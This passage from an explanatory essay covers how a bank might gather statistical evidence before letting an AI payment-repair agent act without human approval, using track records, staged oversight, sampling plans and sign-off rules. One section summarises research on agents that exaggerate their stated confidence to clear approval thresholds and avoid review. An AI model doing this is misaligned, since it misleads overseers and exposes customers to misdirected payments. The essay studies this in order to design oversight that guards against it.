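| Confidence beforehand that the agent meets the goal | Clean repairs needed to show one in 1,600 |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 1,330 |
| 50% | About 5,230 |
| 10% | About 9,140 |

People who want to promote the agent quickly will favor the first row, so the bank has to ask where the 90% comes from. It could reasonably come from tests on old payments with known outcomes, or from a separate software check that blocks most wrong bank codes, but not from the supplier's assurance. People who did not build the agent should set the figure before the count begins.

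A strong prior also increases the evidence needed if something goes wrong. For one of the claims that Zhao and colleagues examined, a single death raised the requirement to 3.9 billion miles for an assessor who began 90% confident that the car was very safe, compared with about 1.2 billion for one who treated every rate as equally likely. A very safe car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death suggests that this car is not very safe.

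A prior saves a bank with 2,000 repairs a day only two days of review, so it is hardly worth arguing for. It matters more at a bank with 20 repairs a day, which would need 240 working days to collect 4,800 repairs. That bank may have to choose between a defensible prior, a less demanding target and keeping its reviewers.

### Rare, very large losses

The bank can measure the rate of ordinary severe errors quite well. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. At the target rate, the hypothetical agent would make 96 severe errors in 77 working days. Estimating the death rate for driverless cars that precisely would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years with a fleet of 100 cars.

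A £5 million payment error is much more like a fatal crash than a misdirected invoice. Suppose the permission had no value limit and the agent completed a year, or 500,000 repairs, without such a loss. By the rule of three, that record is still compatible with an average of three such losses a year, or £15 million, but the bank is willing to lose only £2 million. A clean record has to be three times as long as the interval the bank wants to prove, so to show that such a loss happens less than once in ten years, the bank would need 30 clean years, even if the agent and its work never changed in that time.

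The same limit applies to faults that affect many payments at once. One fault can spoil a whole day's similar cases, so the natural unit is the day, and the bank has only 250 observations a year. A year with no bad days is again compatible with an underlying rate of about three a year.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini considered aircraft systems, for which regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that if an observer starts out knowing nothing about a system and sees it run for some time without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. Likewise, after 4,792 clean repairs, there is an even chance that the next 4,792 will all be clean. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch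 the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Anyone who claims such reliability after a few thousand hours must have believed in it from the start. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better statistics would not help, because there is too little evidence.

A bank that removed approval to gather evidence faster would expose its customers to the risk while it found out whether the agent was safe. The same problem arises with self-driving cars. In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, Derek Jones asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that a large fleet can show afterwards whether the cars were safe, but regulators have to decide beforehand whether to allow it on the road.

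There is no universal number beyond which proof becomes impossible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who thought their earlier work had set one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner can collect, and cheap computing has made far larger simulated tests possible. A bank could replay millions of old payments through its agent in a few days. It would then be uncertain whether the simulation included whatever would cause the £5 million error.

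Littlewood and Strigini's more practical suggestion was to design systems so that nobody has to rely on extreme reliability. At the time, guidelines for British nuclear power stations did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate protection. The invented bank's £10,000 limit and its limit on what one fault can lose before someone finds it serve the same purpose. If a manager later proposes raising either limit because the agent has had a clean year, that record is not enough to justify the change. The bank should first work out the largest loss the new limit would allow and whether it could bear that loss three times a year.

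## Testing whether the record covers hard cases

A track record covers only the cases an agent handled, and sceptics of earned autonomy argue that these are usually the easy ones. A bank sensibly starts a pilot with simple work, and when a difficult case turns up, the agent escalates it or an experienced employee takes it over. The record looks clean partly because employees took on the difficult cases, but the bank cites it as a reason to let the agent work without those employees.

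Suppose the invented bank receives 10,000 stopped payments in a five-day week. Of these, 9,500 are routine, and the agent makes a severe error in 0.02% of them. The other 500 are unusual, for instance because the payee's bank has just merged with another, and the agent's error rate on those is 3%. Employees repair 400 of the unusual payments themselves.

| | Routine repairs | Unusual repairs | Severe errors expected | Error rate |
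|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's record | 9,500 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.05% (one in 1,960) |
| If the agent did everything | 9,500 | 500 | 16.9 | 0.17% (one in 590) |

The record meets the bank's target of one severe error in 1,600 repairs, but the agent's error rate on the full workload would be over three times higher, well above the target. A year of the same kind of evidence wouldn't help, because the bank would only get a more precise estimate of the agent's 0.05% error rate on a selection of easier payments.

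The figure would stay accurate if employees kept taking the same 400 payments a week. But removing approval can unintentionally end that arrangement. If reviewers spotted the unusual payments while working through the queue, those payments will go unnoticed once the reviews stop.

### How much results vary between cases

The gap between 0.02% and 3% is invented, but real agents' results also vary greatly from case to case. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 507 simulated business tasks, 20 times each. The tasks came from retail, travel booking, car insurance, staff support at a consultancy and IT support at an online bank. An attempt passed only if the agent made every required change to the records and no others.

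Claude Opus 5, the best model overall, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. It passed 47.5% of the tasks 20 times in a row and succeeded only about 36% of the time on the rest. If it had the same chance on every task, it would almost never have passed one 20 times in a row. A pilot that happened to use only the tasks it always passed would have produced a perfect record. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 69% of attempts at retail tasks and 8% of attempts at car insurance tasks.

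These tasks are harder than correcting a country code, and most of the failures would not have sent money to the wrong place. In 96% of Opus 5's failures, the main problem was not recovering from something like a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. Wrong updates that it carried out successfully, the closest equivalent to a misdirected payment, were only 2% of failures but still about one in 150 attempts.

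An agent that fails a task may fail it again on another attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, divides its tasks into tiers labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". In the divert tier, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash was less reliable on the stop tier than on the go tier, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern, so a bank can't assume that cases that are hard for one agent will be hard for another.

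There is less evidence from banking. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a test in which an agent serves simulated bank customers and has to find the relevant rules in about 700 policy documents. Leading models at the time completed around 25% of the 97 tasks on a single try. They completed only about 40% even when they were given the important documents at the start, so finding the right rule was only part of the difficulty. Newer models may do better, but a bank would still need to know which tasks they fail.

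### Shocks, fraud and unsupervised work

A record also leaves out conditions that did not occur while the bank was collecting it. In March 2022, the European Union cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. A record from autumn 2021 would have contained no payments affected by that decision. When a record contains no cases of a given kind, the upper bound on the agent's error rate for that kind is 100%.

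A shock can also change the mix of cases. If unusual payments rose from 5% to 20% of the invented bank's total and the agent handled them all, it would make about 12 severe errors a day instead of three or four, even if it handled each kind of payment as well as before. Mills warns that reliance on similar models could create correlated behaviour and common points of failure across the financial system. A receiving bank that would normally query an odd payment might be using the same model and miss the problem too.

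The record has a different kind of gap for fraud, because fraudsters respond to the bank's decision. Once the bank stops requiring human approval for one type of repair, that type becomes easier to exploit, because a thief has only the agent to fool. A thief who controls one customer's account can send small payments with deliberate mistakes and see which ones arrive without a query. Mills expects AI to make fraud faster, cheaper and harder to spot, and criminals to exploit existing weaknesses far more quickly.

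If the invented agent exactly met its target error rate of one in 1,600, one successful fraud a day would raise that rate to one in 890. The record from the approval period could not have revealed this, because thieves had no reason to choose that route until approval ended. The permission gives some protection because it bars the agent from changing account numbers. A thief who forged a notice that a supplier had moved to another bank would succeed only by having an account there with the supplier's existing account number.

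The agent may also behave differently without supervision, because a person who intervenes partway through a task changes what happens next (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, *READY or Not*, 2026).

### When the agent's confidence decides what people review

A bank might ask the agent to state its confidence in each repair and send only the doubtful ones to employees. This saves a lot of work, but it can hide the errors the bank needs to find. A reviewer may catch a mistake if the agent reports low confidence, but if it reports high confidence, the payment goes out and no reviewer adds the error to the record. The bank may then conclude that high-confidence repairs are correct because it has no corrections for them.

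Chatrath and colleagues tested how well AI systems' stated confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. They gave 16 systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. On the half of the cases used to develop review rules, they measured the chance that a random correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%, and the systems scored between 56% and 71%. More accurate systems were no better at this. Google's Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases.

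Claude Sonnet 5, one of the better systems, answered 72.5% of the questions correctly overall and 83.7% of the half it was most confident about, so that half still contained about 30% of its errors. If the invented agent did all 2,000 daily repairs and ranked its own work equally well, the 1,000 repairs it was most confident about would contain about one severe error a day. Releasing them without review would miss the target of one in 1,600.

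A model's confidence scores can still help a bank decide where to use its reviewers. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but Chatrath and colleagues calculated that people would have to review 30% of Sonnet 5's cases and 39% of GPT-5.4's to show at least 76% reliability, assuming reviewers are right 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and it could meet the target only if people reviewed every case.

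*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) offers a more careful method, which selects outputs for people to check to keep the error rate near a target. In tests on data labelling, error rates generally stayed close to the target, and the method needed fewer checks when it first calibrated the AI's confidence scores. But the tests treated the human label as correct. A payment reviewer who misses 40% of severe errors would make the error rate look lower than it is.

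### The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma

Better models might report their confidence more accurately, but Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that incentives can also distort these reports. They consider an agent that reports its confidence before each action and can act alone only if the reported confidence is high enough. They define helpfulness as choosing the action with the highest value for the task, calibration as reporting confidence equal to the true chance of success in each case, and autonomy as the average probability that the agent's report wins approval.

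The paper proves that no agent can achieve the maximum on all three if, for some tasks, even the most valuable action has a chance of success below the approval threshold. If the agent chooses that action and reports its chances honestly, it falls below the threshold and cannot act alone. To act alone, it has to exaggerate its chances or choose a safer, less useful action.

This result shouldn't trouble a bank by itself, since the bank wants hard payments to stop. The reason for concern is what happens if training rewards the agent for winning approval as well as for accurate confidence. Suppose the penalty for inaccurate confidence is c × (r − p)², where r is the reported confidence, p is the true chance of success and c is the weight on accuracy. If approval brings a reward of A and the threshold is t, exaggerating just enough to reach the threshold pays when:

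A > c × (t − p)²

With a threshold of 95% and a true chance of 85%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × c, so exaggerating would be worthwhile even if the reward for approval were just over a hundredth of the weight on accuracy.

Whether this applies to a bank depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | Does it fit the invented bank? |
|---|---|
| Approval depends on the agent's reported confidence | Only if the bank chooses such a rule. Its permission uses other triggers, such as disagreement between sources |
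| Some tasks fall below the threshold | Yes. Unusual repairs succeed 97% of the time, so a 99% threshold would stop them |
| The agent has private knowledge of its chance of success | Only partly, judging by how poorly stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones |
| The agent's reward rises with approval | Not necessarily. It depends on how the supplier trains the model and how the bank chooses between versions |

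The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a bank that buys a finished model doesn't usually train it. But choosing between versions can have a similar effect to training. A project manager who tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the fewest escalations may be selecting for overconfidence.

The experiment by Lovén and colleagues relied on selection of this kind. They took up to 32 answers from a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to each of 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and kept the answer that scored best on a combination of accurate confidence and clearing the threshold. Calibration error was 41% higher when they gave clearing the threshold a heavy weight than when they gave it none. Two other small models showed the same pattern. Because the researchers built the reward for approval into the test, the result shows that such a reward can worsen calibration,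 but not how often commercial agents have one. They inferred confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its words. In an earlier run that asked for confidence directly, 93% of the selected answers came with a confidence of 100%.

A bank can detect exaggerated confidence by comparing reported confidence with actual results, but smaller exaggerations take more cases to detect. By the paper's formula, about 600 checked cases are enough to detect an exaggeration of ten percentage points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a real one. About 2,400 are enough for five points. Exaggeration is easier to detect when reported confidence is close to 100%. The invented bank receives 100 unusual payments a day, so it could check 600 in six days. A bank that received one a day would need 600 days.

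The bank must make this comparison separately for hard cases. If the agent did all the repairs in the opening example, it would get 99.83% of them right. It could then report 99.83% confidence in every repair, and its confidence would match its results on average. But every unusual payment would also clear a 99% threshold. Lovén and colleagues note that standard calibration audits would not expose this problem, so they define calibration case by case.

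They also propose two solutions. One is to fix in advance which tasks the agent may do alone, enforce that limit, and pass all other tasks to someone competent. The other is to get the confidence estimate from a separate critic that gains nothing from approval. The critic would need as much information about each case as the agent has, and its mistakes would let some hard cases through.

### Separate records and a realistic case mix

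Defenders of earned autonomy can accept most of the sceptics' argument and make narrower claims about reliability. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a bank state how autonomously its agent works, in what setting, with which permitted actions and under what controls. The bank could then call the agent reliable only within those limits, and not at all if the agent failed one critical safety requirement, however good its average performance. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator. The proposal is a working draft and does not show that agents assessed in this way make fewer errors.

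To make a narrower claim, the invented bank would keep separate records for routine and unusual repairs. If errors are independent and reviewers catch 60% of them, each record needs about 8,000 repairs with no caught severe error. The agent handles 1,900 routine repairs a day, so it could complete the routine record in a little over four days. It handles only 20 unusual repairs a day, so that record would take 400 working days. This would fall to 80 working days if employees let the agent propose repairs for all 100 unusual payments a day and approved each one individually.

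The bank would detect a poor record much sooner. At an error rate of 3%, the agent would make about three severe errors in its first 100 unusual repairs, and the bank would know within days that this record was unlikely to justify promotion.

Keeping separate records leaves fewer cases in each. If the bank divided its unusual payments into ten equal groups, proving the agent's reliability in each group would take ten times as long. The bank also has to classify each payment before it knows the result. Otherwise, staff could reclassify a failed routine repair as unusual and remove it from the routine record.

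Separate records allow the bank to reweight its results, which means combining the error rates in the proportions it expects in future. In the opening example, 95% of payments are routine and 5% are unusual:

(0.95 × 0.02%) + (0.05 × 3%) = 0.17%

This recovers the agent's error rate on the full workload from the selective record and lets the bank calculate the rate for a different case mix. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that decisions about deploying agents vary with the sample of tasks and their mix of difficulty, so a bank should state the mix behind any error rate it quotes.

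The calculation is less precise than it looks because the agent handled only 100 unusual payments. Three errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate on unusual payments of 0.6% to 8.5%, so the reweighted rate could be as low as one in 2,000 or as high as one in 225.

Reweighting also assumes that those 100 payments resemble the 400 that employees took. They may not, since employees had reason to take the hardest ones. The bank could test this by giving the agent a random sample of the 400, without letting it release them, and comparing its proposals with the employees' repairs.

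### Replaying incidents and constructing hard cases

The bank can use replay to test the agent on conditions missing from its current record. It gives the agent the files of old payments as they stood at the time, prevents it from releasing anything and compares its proposals with what employees eventually established. Past incidents are especially useful for finding gaps. Suppose the invented bank's payment incidents over ten years had 12 causes, and only seven of them appear in the agent's record. The bank still has to test the agent on the other five.

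But even a perfect replay is weak evidence of how often the agent would fail. If it handled 50 past incidents correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for similar cases would be 5.8%. Old incidents also reflect the mistakes of people and older software, which may differ from those of an AI agent. And if the bank keeps adjusting the agent until it passes all 50, the result shows only that the bank can fix failures it already knows about.

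The bank can reduce this last problem by setting some incidents aside until the agent is ready. Chatrath and colleagues did something similar when they used half of their cases to choose rules for human review and the other half to test them. When the rules only had to meet the reliability target on the first half, 46% of them also met it on the second. That share rose to 95% when the rules had to beat the target by five percentage points on the first half.

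The bank has to construct cases for conditions that have never occurred. It could write a forged supplier notice, make two reference sources disagree or simulate a day when a large foreign bank closes. Hsu and colleagues also suggest testing whether the agent recognises a case outside its permitted work and stops. The bank should run each case several times. In tests by Li and colleagues, one model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 11% in all 20.

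Constructed cases cover only what their writers think of, and they can be too clear-cut. Li and colleagues removed tasks with ambiguous goals or outcomes they could not verify, which makes sense for a test scored by software, but a payment often stops because its details are ambiguous. The bank should include cases with no safe repair, where the right answer is to pass the payment to an employee.

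### Permission for routine repairs only

The simplest reply to the sceptics is to let the agent work without approval only on routine repairs, which its record covers. Its severe error rate on these is one in 5,000, well within the target. Employees would still approve or repair the 100 unusual payments each day. At one minute a check, the bank would save nearly 32 of the 33 hours it now spends on approval, so it would gain little by including the hard cases.

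Something still has to identify the unusual payments before the agent releases them. In the opening example, this check could miss up to 137 of the 500 unusual payments a week without pushing the agent's error rate above one in 1,600. That assumes the missed payments are no harder than the other unusual ones, which is optimistic, because a bank code that changed yesterday can look routine and fraudsters will try to make their payments look routine too.

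The sorting rule should use facts that the agent cannot alter, such as the payment's destination, the customer's history and whether the reference sources agree. Bank employees should also check a random sample of the payments that the rule treats as routine. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that assess other AI systems in medicine, recommends a similar random review of unflagged cases by auditors who cannot see the first verdict.

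This check works quickly because sorting mistakes are much more common than severe errors. If the rule missed 137 unusual payments a week, a random sample of 100 payments a day from those labeled routine would include about seven of them a week. The same sample would include a severe error only about once in 16 working days, so the bank would probably notice the sorting failures well before it could measure their effect on the error rate.

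## Removing approval in steps

A bank can remove approval from routine repairs in several steps and learn something different about the agent at each one. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common forms of oversight: approval before an action, review of the result before the agent commits it, and triggers that halt an otherwise independent agent at a warning sign.

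The table combines these into five stages for the invented bank, which receives 1,900 routine and 100 unusual payments a day. It assumes that 500 of the routine payments are above £1,000.

| Stage | What happens to a repair | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Employees make every repair without seeing the agent's proposal, which has no effect | 167 hours |
| Approval of all actions | The agent proposes and an employee accepts, changes or rejects | 33 hours |
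| Approval of exceptions | Employees approve the unusual repairs and those above £1,000. The agent releases the other 1,400, and employees review 5% of them | 11 hours |
| Delay with a veto | Routine repairs above £1,000 wait 30 minutes and then go out unless an employee stops them | 3 hours, plus time spent watching the queue |
| Retained sample | The agent releases all routine repairs at once. Employees review a random 5% and still approve the unusual ones | 3 hours |

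### What each stage reveals

Comparing the agent's answers with those of employees who haven't seen them gives the most reliable evidence, because the employees can't simply agree with the agent. It also measures the employees' own error rate, which the bank needs if it wants to hold the agent to a human standard. Someone has to review each disagreement to find out who was wrong. If the agent and the employees differ on 2% of 2,000 daily payments, that is 40 reviews a day. The comparison doesn't reveal errors that both make in the same way.

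Having reviewers approve every action is much cheaper and still gives the bank 2,000 judged cases a day. But reviewers now see the agent's answer before they form their own, so the bank has to measure how many of the agent's errors they catch.

The third stage is the first in which some payments go out unreviewed, so the retained sample has to begin here, not at the end. The £1,000 limit caps the loss on each payment. A fault that affected 3% of the 1,400 daily payments within the limit would misdirect 42 a day and lose at most £42,000, compared with up to £570,000 a day if the agent released all routine repairs up to £10,000. Reviewers still approve the 500 larger payments each day, which builds the record for the next step. If errors are independent and reviewers catch 60% of them, the 8,000 clean repairs needed would take 16 working days.

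Giving employees time to veto payments saves work only if they leave some unread. Checking all 500 larger payments before they went out would take an employee more than eight hours a day, the same as approving them. The absence of a veto is therefore evidence that a payment was correct only if the log records that someone opened it. The delay is more useful for stopping similar payments after someone finds an error. If a fault affected 15 of the 500, about one of them would be waiting at any given time with a half-hour delay. Holding payments until the evening could stop all 15, but customers would get their money later.

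In the final stage, the bank relies on the random sample to see what is reaching customers. Suppose a fault misdirects 57 of the 1,900 routine payments a day. Each misdirected payment has a 5% chance of being selected, and the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching the error if it is. The bank then has an 82% chance of finding the fault on the first day and a 97% chance by the end of the second. A fault that caused one severe error a day would take 33 working days to find on average.

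Approving only exceptions removes 22 of the 33 hours of daily review, and the last two stages together remove only eight more. A bank unsure about the larger payments could stop at the third stage and keep most of the benefit.

Other proposals have similar stages but do not settle how much evidence a bank needs. *Soei* (2026) sets out five levels for coding agents. At the middle level, people review only the claims that the system has marked as unverified or contested. At the next, they audit samples. This suits software, where a machine can often check a claim by rerunning a test. A bank can check the code on a payment against a directory, but that doesn't confirm which company the customer meant to pay. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages through which an agent advances by demonstrating reliability.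 It gives no numerical threshold, and its example of an email agent is only an illustration.

### The Digital Apprentice rule

Weber and Taneja apply their promotion rule to non-overlapping windows of consecutive outputs on one skill. If ρ(W) is the correction rate in window W, the agent can rise a tier after window t only if that rate is both falling and low:

ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃) and ρ(Wₜ) ≤ a fixed ceiling

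The rule also requires a pass from the quality scorer, if there is one, and a recorded human authorisation.

The requirement to improve excludes a flawless agent and can also hold back a good one. Suppose reviewers correct a steady 2% of an agent's proposals, and each window contains 2,000 proposals. Any change in the correction rate is then due to chance, so the rate will be lower than it was three windows earlier only about 48% of the time. The agent would probably pass within a few windows, so the requirement would mainly delay it. But if reviewers correct only one proposal in 20,000, the chance of passing in each window falls to 9%. If the ceiling were 5%, an agent whose correction rate had fallen from 10% to 4% would meet both conditions on corrections.

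Requiring the correction rate to fall makes more sense in the system Weber and Taneja designed the requirement for, where the agent learns a professional's methods from corrections and a falling rate suggests that it is learning. A payment agent does not have to learn as it works, so a bank could instead require that the correction rate has not risen by more than chance would explain.

The same formula also applies to two very different promotions: from isolated drafts to proposals that a person approves, and from those proposals to independent action. A wrong promotion does much more harm in the second case, so a bank should at least set a lower ceiling for it. Because the rule counts every correction equally, the bank would also need its separate test for severe errors.

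In a small pilot by Weber and Taneja, the average quality score that a language model gave the system's outputs rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received a structured account of a professional's methods. The pilot provides some evidence that the system can improve its drafts, but it did not test promotion.

### Slow increases and fast cuts

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied a rule that adjusts an agent's authority while it works, without waiting for a signature. The trust-responsive authorization policy combines three measures, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

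readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The score falls into one of six bands, which correspond to authority levels 0 to 5. To rise one level, the agent must score at least 0.05 above the top of its current band three times in a row. If its score drops by more than 0.10 between two checks, its authority falls immediately to the level that matches the new score.

Shihab and colleagues ran the policy on 100 simulated histories of 100 checks each. Conditions worsened at check 40 and began to recover at check 60. They compared the policy with a symmetric one, which needs three observations in a row to move in either direction.

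When conditions worsened suddenly, the trust-responsive policy cut the agent's authority immediately in every history, while the symmetric policy took two checks longer. During the 20 bad checks, the agent had more authority than its score supported for an average of 0.8 checks under the trust-responsive policy and 9.8 under the symmetric policy. After conditions began to improve, the trust-responsive policy first raised authority after about 11 checks, compared with 17 for the symmetric policy.

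The results reversed when the same decline took five, ten or 20 checks. The trust-responsive policy cut authority in only four of these 300 runs. On average, it left authority too high for 16 to 19 of the 20 bad checks, compared with about ten under the symmetric policy. The trust-responsive policy did worse because its fast cut depends on how quickly the score falls, not how low it is. An agent that started at 0.70 and lost 0.08 at each check would reach 0.30 after five checks. That score supports only level 1, but the agent would still be at level 4.

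A gradual decline is quite plausible in payment repair, for instance if unusual payments slowly become more common. A bank that used such a policy would also need to reduce the agent's authority whenever the score fell below a fixed floor, however slowly it fell. Shihab and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Their simulation contained no real agent, and its six levels carried no actual permissions, so it can reveal a flaw in the rule but cannot show whether the score would predict wrong payments.

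Shajari would object to the single score because it lets an agent make up for very risky conditions with a good history. In the formula above, a rise in trust of 0.4 cancels out a rise in risk from 0 to 1. Shajari prefers separate permissions, so a trading agent might qualify to trade a few easily sold instruments in small amounts while remaining barred from borrowing, derivatives and transfers of funds. Shajari also suggests a cooling-off period between changes to keep an agent from switching back and forth between levels.

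### Dodge's sampling plan

Factories faced a similar problem long before AI. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for inspecting a production line without checking every item:

1. Inspect every item until i in a row are clean.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of items, chosen without bias. When one of these is defective, return to step 1.

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out the formulas. If a share p of items are defective and q = 1 − p, the average number of items that pass by during full inspection (u) and during sampling (v) are:

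u = (1 − qⁱ) ÷ (p × qⁱ)

v = 1 ÷ (f × p)

The share of all items that inspectors check (F) and the share that reach customers with a defect are then:

F = (u + f × v) ÷ (u + v) = f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × qⁱ)

defects passing = p × (1 − F)

At an error rate of 1% and with a 5% sample, each sampling period lasts 2,000 items on average. The rest depends heavily on the length of the required clean run.

| Clean run required (i) | Average length of full inspection | Share inspected | Errors passing |
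|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 173 items | 13% | 0.87% |
| 300 | 1,940 items | 52% | 0.48% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million items | 99.9% | 0.0008% |

Requiring a run of 100 clean items barely protects customers, because a process with a 1% error rate completes one 37% of the time. At the same error rate, a run of 1,000 is so unlikely that full inspection almost never ends. The plan's strength is that the bank doesn't need to know the error rate in advance. If full inspection ends after 100 clean items in a row (i = 100) and 5% of items are inspected after that (f = 5%), at most 1.5% of items pass with a defect at any constant error rate, because a worse process spends more of its time under full inspection.

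Suppose the invented bank used Dodge's plan with a clean run of 4,792 repairs, a 5% sample and perfect reviewers. An agent ten times as reliable as the target would need review on 7% of its repairs. An agent exactly at the target of one severe error in 1,600 would alternate between about 15 working days of full review and 16 of sampling. It would make about 20 severe errors in each sampling period, and 19 would reach customers before the sample caught one. The bank would also have to find four or five full-time reviewers every few weeks and then release them.

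Hryniewicz describes several variants that reduce this switching. One plan returns to full inspection only if a second defect appears soon after the first. Others have several sampling levels, so a defect moves the process back one level instead of to full inspection. These plans disrupt staff less but react more slowly when quality has collapsed.

Australia uses this approach at its borders. Under the Department of Agriculture's *Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)*, importers of certain plant and animal products earn a lower inspection rate by passing a set number of inspections in a row, and return to 100% inspection if they fail one. The department sets the lower rate and the required number of passes separately for each type of import and reviews them regularly. Decrouez and Robinson's *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans* describes a related scheme for food.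 Inspectors check every consignment of higher-risk food until five in a row pass, then 25% until another 20 pass, then 5%. Intermediate sampling rates would also work well for bank agents, although five correct payments would be almost no evidence about severe errors.

### Where the factory comparison fails

Dodge assumed statistical control, which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines as every item having the same probability of a defect, independently of the other items. An agent can break both conditions, because its error rate changes with its instructions and its cases, and one fault can cause errors throughout a batch.

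The plan still offers some protection without this assumption. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that it guarantees a limit on the errors that pass, but a different limit from Dodge's. Hryniewicz gives the formula:

worst case = (1 − f) ÷ (1 + i × f)

With i = 100 and f = 5%, the worst case is 15.8%, more than ten times the 1.5% for a constant error rate. It occurs if an "evil demon" sends 100 clean items during full inspection and then only defects. Inspectors would catch a defect after 20 items on average, so 19 defects would get through in every 120 items. Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this hardly realistic in a factory. It is more plausible in a bank, where a fraudster may notice that checks have become rare and only then send forged supplier notices.

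The standard formulas also assume that inspectors never miss a defect. *Short-Run Contexts and Imperfect Testing for Continuous Sampling Plans* (Rodriguez, 2019) simulated batches of 3,200 items, of which 2% were defective. The plan required 100 consecutive items with no defects found, then checked every fifth item. When the test caught only 80% of the defects it examined, the share of items that passed with a defect rose from 0.66% to 1.07%, while the share inspected fell from 67% to 58%. Inspection fell because the plan counted missed defects as clean items. A bank whose reviewers catch only 60% of severe errors would have the same problem.

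In Dodge's plan, inspectors also replace each defect they find before it reaches a customer. A bank that reviews its sample after the agent has released the payments learns about errors too late to prevent them, but it can still look for related ones. Derman and colleagues proposed a version in which inspectors who find a defect in the sample check the whole segment it came from. With a 5% sample, the bank would check the other 19 payments in the segment. If it groups similar payments together, it may find related errors while some of the money is still recoverable.

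Ending full inspection after a clean run also makes a process look better than it is, because the count stops just after a stretch without errors. In simulations by Decrouez and Robinson, with a required run of 50 and a true error rate of 1%, the average estimate at that point was only 0.71%. So the bank should not use an error rate estimated at that point to forecast the agent's errors after promotion.

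### Who signs a promotion

Dodge's plan reduces inspection automatically. A bank would do better to let its systems tighten control automatically but require a signature every time before loosening it. Under Shajari's test, a change counts as a promotion if it would let through a consequential request that the old limits would have stopped, whether through a higher value limit, a wider scope or fewer approvals. Raising the £1,000 limit to £10,000 would therefore need its own evidence and signature, even though the agent already works alone on smaller payments. Otherwise a manager could greatly expand the agent's permissions through small changes that nobody examined together.

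Promotion can follow the maker-checker principle. At the invented bank, the head of payment operations proposes it, because that person knows the work and owns the permission. A risk team that did not build the agent and gains nothing from the savings then challenges the proposal. The team should recalculate the upper bound from the original log, have someone repair a random sample of the approved payments blind, and choose some of the hard test cases itself. The executive responsible for payments makes and signs the decision.

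The executive could overrule the risk team, but would have to record why. A bank could instead give the risk team a veto, which would protect better against pressure to cut costs. But the executive would then answer to regulators for a decision that the risk team could block. For a first promotion, when nobody at the bank has experience of removing approval, the veto seems worth this drawback.

The promotion file should let someone who was not involved reconstruct the decision. The entries below are invented.

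| Part of the file | Entry for the step to approval of exceptions |
|---|---|
| Change | Release routine repairs up to £1,000 without approval |
| Version | The exact model, prompt and tools that produced the record |
| Test, fixed before the count began | No severe error caught in 38,400 routine repairs, each at least 20 working days old |
| Result | None caught. With a 60% detection rate and an allowance for batches, the upper bound is one in 1,600 |
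| Earlier attempts | One count failed in March after two severe errors |
| Gaps in the record | Five of 12 causes of past incidents, tested only by replay |
| Largest loss from one fault | £42,000 a day if it affects 3% of payments |
| Challenge | The risk team's objections and the answers to them |
| After promotion | A 5% retained sample, the events that restore approval and an expiry date |

The entry for earlier attempts is easy to leave out, but it matters because each new count gives the agent another chance to pass by luck.

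### Why permissions should expire

If an agent's permission to act without human approval has an expiry date, the approval requirement returns on that date unless someone justifies renewing the permission. Without an expiry date, the permission continues until someone objects, even if nobody reviews it. Shajari also applies expiry to evidence, so expired evidence cannot support a promotion.

The length of each permission should depend on how quickly the bank can gather new evidence from the retained sample. At the last stage, the invented bank reviews 95 routine repairs a day. A random sample seldom includes several payments from the same batch, so the bank needs only about 9,500 clean reviews to meet its target again, rather than 38,400. Those reviews take 100 working days, and late errors need another 20 to surface, so the evidence is ready just before the six-month permission expires.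 If the bank cut the sample to 2% to save money, it would need more than 220 working days of reviews and would have to renew the permission on incomplete evidence or let it lapse.

### Pressure to cut costs

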